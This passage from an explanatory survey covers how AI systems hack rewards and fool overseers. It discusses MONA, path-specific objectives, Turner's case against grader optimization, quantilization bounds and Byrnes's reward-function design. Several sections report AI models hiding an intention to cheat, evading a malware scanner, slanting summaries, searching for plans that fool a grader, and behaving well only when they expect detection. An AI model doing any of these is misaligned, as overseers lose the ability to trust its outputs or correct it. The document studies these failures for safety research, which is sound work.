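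Penalties can also teach an AI to evade detection, as with the model that learned to hide its intention to cheat. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an AI that earns money by sending ransomware. Under ordinary training, it learns to compress the code so that a scanner misses it. Under MONA, the AI gains nothing from compressing the code unless the overseer thinks this makes the action more useful.

These results come from environments designed to contain a multi-step hack, and a model that is now old. In the programming task, the researchers also had to tell the model that it was a bad programmer, because otherwise it performed too well for training to improve it. They tried a fourth environment, in which two AIs could collude in auctions, but ordinary training did not settle on collusion either, so that environment provided no comparison.

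*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) returned to the grid with the camera and confirmed from the released data that ordinary training hacked the reward in 91.5% of cases, against 0.0% for MONA with a perfect overseer. It also tested overseers that had to learn what to approve. With the best of these, the agent never hacked the reward, but it did the intended task in only 11.9% of cases, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. This suggests that an imperfect overseer can stop an agent from hacking the reward without getting it to do the task reliably, though the learned overseers came from short pilot runs and more training might help.

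### What the overseer has to foresee

An overseer who rates proposals has to predict what each one will lead to. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would probably have rated it poorly, so MONA would have had trouble teaching it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA can improve on an expert. If the approval for each action equals the score the expert would achieve after it, the trained AI scores at least as well as the expert. But this requires the overseer to forecast the expert's results accurately, which a human may not be able to do.

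The performance lost by rating proposals depends on how well people can measure results. In Go, winning can be measured exactly, so training on outcomes can find excellent moves that nobody understands. In the programming task, the measure was poor, and ordinary training produced worse programs than MONA. The case for rating proposals is therefore strongest where people cannot trust the score.

The overseer's rating scale matters too, because the AI may be uncertain how the overseer will rate an action. In an example from Arbital's essay, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the rest, Arthur expects 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for stopping, so it crosses. Hugh can prevent this by basing his ratings on what is at stake. If he gives 1 for crossing a sound bridge, 0 for crossing one that collapses,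 and 0.995 for stopping in either case, Arthur stops.

An overseer who struggles to foresee an action's results might want to test it first, but this brings back the original problem. In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues rated each summary by the decision that a fixed copy of the model made after reading it. The AI again learned to slant its summaries by nationality, because this swayed the copy's decisions. Better forecasters can cause similar trouble. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it was expected to score well. Overseers are safest when they approve only actions they can see a good reason for, but this also limits the AI the most.

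A proposal can also mislead the person who reads it. Rating it in advance prevents its effects from changing the rating, but its wording can still influence the rating. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that letting an AI explain its proposals makes this kind of hack more likely. MONA does not protect against hacks that take only one step, such as flattering a user in a single reply or writing a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. Designers have to keep each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate, but a very capable AI might do unacceptable harm in a step that looks small.

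Christiano recognises that an AI that maximises approval might find actions that Hugh rates highly only because he misunderstands them, and that searching widely through proposals makes this more likely. He still expects approval-directed designs to fail more gently than designs with a fixed goal. If Hugh became apathetic and rated actions superficially, for example, Arthur would do careless work and people would soon notice. This argument is convincing for random or lazy errors, but less so for a consistent blind spot, because people may not notice its effects. Arbital's *In defense of maximization* suggests that other AI systems of comparable ability could help the overseer by pointing out misunderstandings and the best objections, or by arguing for a different proposal. The overseer would then have to judge the argument, which may be easier than judging the action alone.

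In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use MONA yet, except where even rare hidden failures would be intolerable, because they expected people to detect and fix reward hacking in the systems of the time. They also noted that MONA removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning creates. A model that has acquired a motive to tamper from another source could still act on it.

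### Leaving out the value of changed opinions

Where people cannot foresee results well enough to rate proposals, designers could let results count but exclude any benefit that comes from influencing something they want to protect. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, develop this idea for what they call delicate state. This is any part of the world, such as a user's political opinions, for which it is hard to write a reward and easy to do harm on purpose. The AI compares actions by

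U(a, Z_d),

where U is the total reward and Z_d is how the delicate part would have developed if the AI had taken a default action d. A news service could then earn credit for articles that suit a reader's present opinions, but not for the extra clicks it would get by changing them.

The paper's simplest example is an agent that wants to reach an ice cream. The long path is worth 1, because the ice cream melts on the way. The short path is worth 10, but a person is standing on it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and collects the 10. The path-specific agent calculates as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does. Pushing then gains nothing, so it takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, however, the agent takes the short path. It does not use the person as a means, but it also has no reason of its own to keep them out of the river.

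Several designs are special cases of this one, including decoupled approval, counterfactual reward functions and judging the future by today's reward function. They differ in how they fill in the part of the world that the agent must not exploit. None of them can get Z_d directly from experience, because the AI observes only what happens after its actual action. For plans longer than one step, experiments alone cannot identify the effect that the formula needs, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions about cause and effect.

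The approach is safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that an AI that isn't trying to influence it is unlikely to do harm by accident. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested this with a simulated service that recommended articles to ten types of user. Path-specific objectives slowed the change in users' preferences but did not stop it, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. The simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their preferences. Accurate recommendations changed them faster because they kept showing each user the same topics.

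## Should an AI aim at human evaluations at all?

Most of the designs so far aim the AI at some human judgement and then try to stop it from interfering with that judgement. In a series of posts from 2022, Turner argues that this aim is a mistake even if the AI cannot tamper with anything.

The posts concern designs in which an actor proposes plans and a grader scores them. Turner calls a design grader optimization if the actor tries mainly or only to increase the grader's output. Suppose the designers want diamonds, and the grader is an expert who reads each plan and estimates how many diamonds it will produce. A plan can score highly because it would produce many diamonds or because something in it makes the expert overestimate. The actor has no preference between the two, so its search finds plans that the expert overestimates as readily as plans that would produce many diamonds.

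Idealising the grader does not remove the problem. Turner imagines enhanced humans who study a plan for 5,000 years before writing down a number to rate it. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, so Turner expects that some long plan would impair these people's thinking and make them stop early and write down an enormous number. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, replied that a careful grader would spend the first 4,999 years improving its own judgement, and would return an error if it still could not evaluate the plan safely. Turner answered that this works only if the procedure gives a sound output for every possible plan.

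The procedure goal is therefore vulnerable too. Dewey's observation-utility maximizer has no reason to seize the box that scores its plans, but if it searches all plans for the one with the highest score, it may well choose one that the box scores wrongly. An apricot AI of this kind would leave the button alone and look for an outcome that the observer would mistakenly endorse.

Turner contrasts two children whose mother wants them to work hard and behave well. One child values hard work and good behaviour, while the other values doing whatever his mother would evaluate as hard work and good behaviour. At first they act alike. Then the second child notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and rates plans a little higher if they bring him near the teacher, so he spends more time there. If he became superintelligent, he might discover that a strange pattern of scribbles on a blackboard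 makes his model of her return a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. The first child would have no reason to draw the scribbles, because drawing them is not hard work.

Simple goals do not seem to make the grader's job much easier. Turner suspects that a superintelligent actor with enough real-world options would also fool a grader that scores plans for petting dogs or planting flowers, and concludes that the problem is probably the design, not the complexity of human values. One exception is a grader that gives 1 to a single exact plan and 0 to all others, but its designers must already know that plan. Turner is about 95% confident that people will not train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter. These are personal judgements that no experiment directly supports.

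### How a wide search finds the errors

The danger grows with the number of plans the actor considers, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose the true value of an ordinary plan is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and the grader scores ordinary plans correctly. One random plan in a million is worthless, but the grader mistakenly gives it a score of 100. The actor draws some plans at random and carries out the one with the highest score.

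| Plans considered | Chance that at least one fools the grader | Average true value of the chosen plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.001% | 9.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 9.98 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 3.7 |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% | 0.0005 |

Searching more widely helps at first, so tests with a weak actor would suggest that the grader works well. Results later decline, even though the grader is no worse in the bottom row than in the top one. This is an extreme case of the optimizer's curse, in which the highest of many estimates tends to be too high. A capable actor might not even need ten million draws, because it could study how the grader reasons and construct a plan that fools it.

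The simulated robot that exploited its frozen reward model in Opryshko and colleagues' experiment is a small-scale example. The risk of exploitation also depends on how an AI uses its grader. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) considers helper models that assist in training or checking a main system. The main system is more likely to exploit a helper that supplies its training signal than one whose output has little to do with its goal, such as a tool that inspects the main system's internals for signs of unwanted goals. The risk rises with the main system's ability and computing resources.

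### Limiting the search

The simplest remedy is to consider fewer plans. In the example, 1,000 would be a good number, but designers could choose it only if they knew roughly how rare the fooling plans were.

Jessica Taylor proposed a more precise limit, called quantilization, in 2016. The designers choose a base distribution γ, which gives each plan a probability, for instance the probability that a person would propose it. The AI ranks the plans by score, keeps the best-scoring plans that together make up a fraction q of the base probability, and draws one of these at random in proportion to γ. If p(a) is the probability that it picks plan a, then

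p(a) ≤ γ(a) / q.

Now let c(a) be the harm that plan a would do, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all plans gives

Σ_a p(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ_a γ(a) · c(a).

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the expected harm of a plan drawn from the base distribution. This bound holds for any kind of harm, so nobody has to list the harmful plans or know what errors the grader makes.

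In the example, a quantilizer that draws from the top 1% of random plans (q = 0.01) has a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking a fooling plan, and its average true value is about 9.95. An AI that maximises the score over all plans always picks a fooling plan and gets a true value of 0. But at q = 0.000001, the quantilizer also picks only fooling plans.

The guarantee depends on the base distribution. If one base plan in a thousand leads to catastrophe and q is also one in a thousand, the bound allows a 100% chance of catastrophe. Turner asks what base distribution and threshold designers should use. He doubts that any threshold would work if all possible plans were equally likely, since plans that make many diamonds might be rarer than plans that fool the grader. Plans that people would propose are a safer base, but they also limit how far the AI can surpass people, because it would be very unlikely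 to choose an excellent plan that almost nobody would think of.

The AI must also sample a whole plan at once. If it instead quantilized each of ten successive actions with q = 0.1, some sequences could become 10^10 times as likely as under the base distribution, and the bound would be too loose to be useful.

Another option is satisficing, in which the AI accepts any plan that scores above some threshold. Turner objects that many plans above a high threshold might still involve building a dangerous superintelligence. Satisficing has no base distribution to compare with, so it offers no similar bound on harm.

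Wei Dai objected to all such limits on practical grounds, because an AI that does not try to find the best plan may lose in economic competition to an equally well-equipped AI that does. Turner replied that a maximiser wastes effort defending its own evaluation against the deceptive plans it generates. Who is right depends on how common such plans are. In the example, the wide search does better up to about a thousand plans and much worse beyond that.

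### Caring about diamonds

Turner's remedy is to give the agent the value itself. In *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading* (2022), a value is an influence that makes an agent favour certain actions in certain situations. A person who values candy might have thousands of these influences. One makes the person reach for candy on seeing it, another makes them plan to get some when they're hungry, and a third makes their mouth water at the word. Someone who lost the third would still value candy. Similarly, one student might care about school a bit more for the grades and another a bit more for the learning, and both will probably do well.

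Turner sketches a program for an agent that values diamonds. The agent starts with a plan to do nothing and uses a generative model to propose five changes. It adopts a change that it predicts would lead to more diamonds, and repeats this until it finds no further improvement. The agent also uses its values to decide what to think about. It might predict that imagining a hostile superintelligence in detail would lead to being tricked by it, and so to fewer diamonds, while studying diamond synthesis would not. It therefore studies synthesis. An actor that wanted only a high score would have reason to seek out the trick.

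Such an agent may still use judgements. Turner describes somebody who thinks of five ways to spend a day with a brother and picks the one that sounds most fun. This person uses a judgement of fun to choose, but isn't looking for the plan that would produce the highest possible judgement. Similarly, people's evaluations of the AI can supply rewards in training, or give the AI information about what it already cares about, without becoming what it cares about. To train an AI that cares about diamonds, for example, Turner suggests rewarding a pretrained model when it collects some.

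Turner accepts that these agents can make serious mistakes. A correspondent imagined the hard-working child reading some popular neuroscience and asking a friend to operate on his brain to make him less distractible. The child would die because he overestimated how good the plan was. But he would have made that error by accident, whereas a grader-optimizing child looks for overestimates on purpose.

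### Does the error move into training?

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, replied that nearly all the alignment proposals that seem to have a chance of helping use people as a source of information about what is good. In all of them, the process by which this information shapes the AI's plans could go wrong. A capable AI selects its plans very strongly, so the results will be bad if it selects for something slightly different from what people want. This could happen in grader optimization because the actor may fool the grader, and with directly instilled values because the agent may have acquired the wrong ones. As an example of the second problem, Shah asked why the mother would not get a child who values challenging things that require hard work, and so enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades.

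An agent trained to value diamonds can also end up valuing something else. If trainers once reward it for a picture of diamonds because they mistake the picture for real diamonds, the agent may come to value pictures. If they reward thoughts about pretty, transparent rocks, it may later fill the universe with quartz. Neither agent would be trying to fool anybody, and each would consider its plan a success.

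Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, made a similar objection. He argued that the AI ends up wanting diamonds as it understands them, which may differ from what the programmer had in mind. Where they differ, the AI will find strategies that seem clever to it but that the programmer would call loopholes. In Byrnes's view, the conflict between actor and grader has only moved, and is now between the AI and its programmer. Byrnes also thought that Turner was really objecting to simple graders that never change. After the two talked, Turner attributed most of the disagreement to unclear writing and added the definition that limits grader optimization to actors whose main aim is the score.

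Charles Foster, another participant, defended Turner by arguing that more has to go right with a grader optimizer. Designers who want it to produce diamonds must make the actor care about the grader's output and also build a grader that the actor cannot exploit, whereas with an agent that has its own values, they only need to make it care about diamonds. Either agent needs an accurate concept of its target, and Foster saw no reason why the concept of a diamond should be much harder to learn than the concept of the grader's output.

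Shah agreed with the count but not with the conclusion. Shah argued that trainers who want to instil the right value have to tell good plans from bad ones, or they will reward the wrong thoughts. If they can do that reliably, they already have most of what a robust grader needs. Foster thought that tools for reading a model's reasoning might solve the problem for both designs, but still preferred direct values, because an actor that wants high scores never wants its restraints to hold. Shah's reason for preferring graders for some tasks was that people often do not know what they want an AI to value, and would rather it followed a process they trust, such as helping them work that out.

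The two sides also disagree about how much small errors matter. Turner expects a small flaw in a value to change behaviour only a little, as losing one candy habit does, but expects an actor to find a small flaw in a grader and exploit it as far as possible. One commenter doubted that small flaws in values have only small effects, since a slight increase in the weight on candy might suddenly make it worthwhile to kill everyone and take their candy. Turner agreed that such abrupt changes would occur, called them a key source of danger, and wanted to learn which flaws cause them. The candy example therefore supports only the claim that some flaws in a value are harmless. An agent that has learned to value pictures of diamonds will still pursue them just as hard as another agent would pursue diamonds.

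A better argument for Turner's side concerns timing. Trainers need to judge correctly only the situations that arise while the value is forming, but a grader must withstand every plan the actor invents for as long as the actor is in use, even after it becomes much smarter. Shah replied that graders can improve too. A good grader could read the actor's reasoning as well as the finished plan, and could reject any plan that would make the actor smarter without also strengthening the grader. An agent with its own values would need similar caution, since it might damage those values as it improved itself. Turner had doubted such schemes from the start, because evaluating a plan is easier than producing one only if the producer isn't trying to exploit the evaluator.

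### Do capable agents search for the best plan?

Turner's diamond program proposes changes, scores them with a diamond evaluator and keeps those that raise the score. Shah also asked how this differed from a grader optimizer. Turner answered that an agent trained with rewards for diamonds would think of ways to make them, while one rewarded for high scores would also think of studying the evaluator's code. Shah replied that the safety of the design then depends on what training rewarded, which the posts had mostly left aside. Turner admitted to having no exact definition of the distinction. Without one, it is hard to tell whether a particular system is a grader optimizer, although the extreme cases remain clear.

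Another commenter argued that the difference would fade as an agent matured. Suppose the hard-working child has to study on a tropical island with an indulgent grandmother. His work habits developed at school, and nothing on the island triggers them. If he has noticed that he values hard work and makes it an explicit goal, he can still get work done and can plan for distractions he has never met. The commenter expects a superintelligence to do this with all its values and combine them into a single utility function. It would then search for whatever scores highest on that function, and any error in the function would matter as much as an error in a grader.

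A reply pointed out that the child would adopt the explicit goal only if his existing habits led him to, and that few people who start out kind abandon kindness for a theory. An AI compiling its values would also risk getting them wrong, and if it needed a successor, it could copy itself instead. The commenter answered that a strongly superintelligent AI would find the compilation easy. Both sides reasoned mostly from models of the human mind, and neither had evidence from the kind of system they were discussing.

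Wei Dai observed that humans think in roughly the way Turner recommends, yet they regularly talk themselves into cults and destructive ideologies. An AI as capable as a society would have to do at least as much thinking as that society, and might come across dangerous ideas as often. Turner accepted this as some evidence that such ideas are common, but held that an intelligent agent would try to avoid them, while a grader optimizer would look for them.

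### What could instil the value?

If an AI should care about people's welfare directly, its training has to produce that care. Byrnes returned to this problem in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025). Designers might give an AI a negative reward for lying. But the AI receives that reward only when somebody detects the lie, so in practice they are penalising the AI for getting caught. Rewording the rule doesn't change this as long as the reward depends only on what an observer can see.

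In a companion post, *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes calls such rewards "behaviorist" and argues that they will eventually produce AIs that behave well only when they expect misbehavior to be detected. The argument is about a future kind of AI that learns as brains do, but Byrnes thinks it applies equally to language models if their abilities come to depend overwhelmingly on reinforcement learning. This is a forecast, but it is consistent with the o3 checkpoints that followed their grader more closely as training went on.

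Byrnes describes agents that plan using a learned value function rather than the reward function itself. Training shapes the value function to approximate future reward, but the two can differ. For example, a person may refuse an addictive drug that would bring reward because they value not becoming an addict. Some alcoholics take a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, which amounts to editing their own reward function to fit their values. This supports Turner's claim that an agent can have values of its own and defend them. But if an AI edited its reward function in the same way, its programmer might be unable to correct the AI.

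Designers then have to decide how long the reward should keep shaping the AI's desires. If they let it continue, the desires may come to fit the reward function too closely, including its errors, and the AI might kidnap people's families to force them to give good feedback. If they stop early, the AI keeps whatever desires it has by then, which depend on the order of its experiences and may give no clear guidance in new situations. Byrnes calls these dangers over-sculpting and under-sculpting and offers no neat solution. Turner's diamond agent depends on training that stops shaping it somewhere between the two.

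According to a comment under *Reward Function Design*, designers who could write the desired motivation exactly into a reward function, instead of relying on human evaluations, would not need a reward function. They could put the motivation straight into the part of the AI that makes plans.

Byrnes looks to human social instincts for another kind of reward. In one thought experiment, an all-powerful being offers a person a series of bargains. On the first day, putting a speck of dust in an alien's eye will save 100,000 people from HIV. By the tenth, the person's spouse will get a small bubble tea if the being destroys a planet of happy aliens. Most people would refuse, even though nobody would ever find out. In Byrnes's account, the brain's reward comes from thoughts as well as visible events. A person can feel bad just from believing that a distant friend is suffering, and proud just from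 imagining what an admired friend would think.

A similar reward for an AI would have to depend on what the AI is thinking, so computing it would require some ability to interpret the AI's internal activity. Byrnes believes the brain has a rudimentary version of this ability. After years of work, Byrnes has hypotheses about how it operates, but says they still need much more evidence, especially from maps of the brain's connections.
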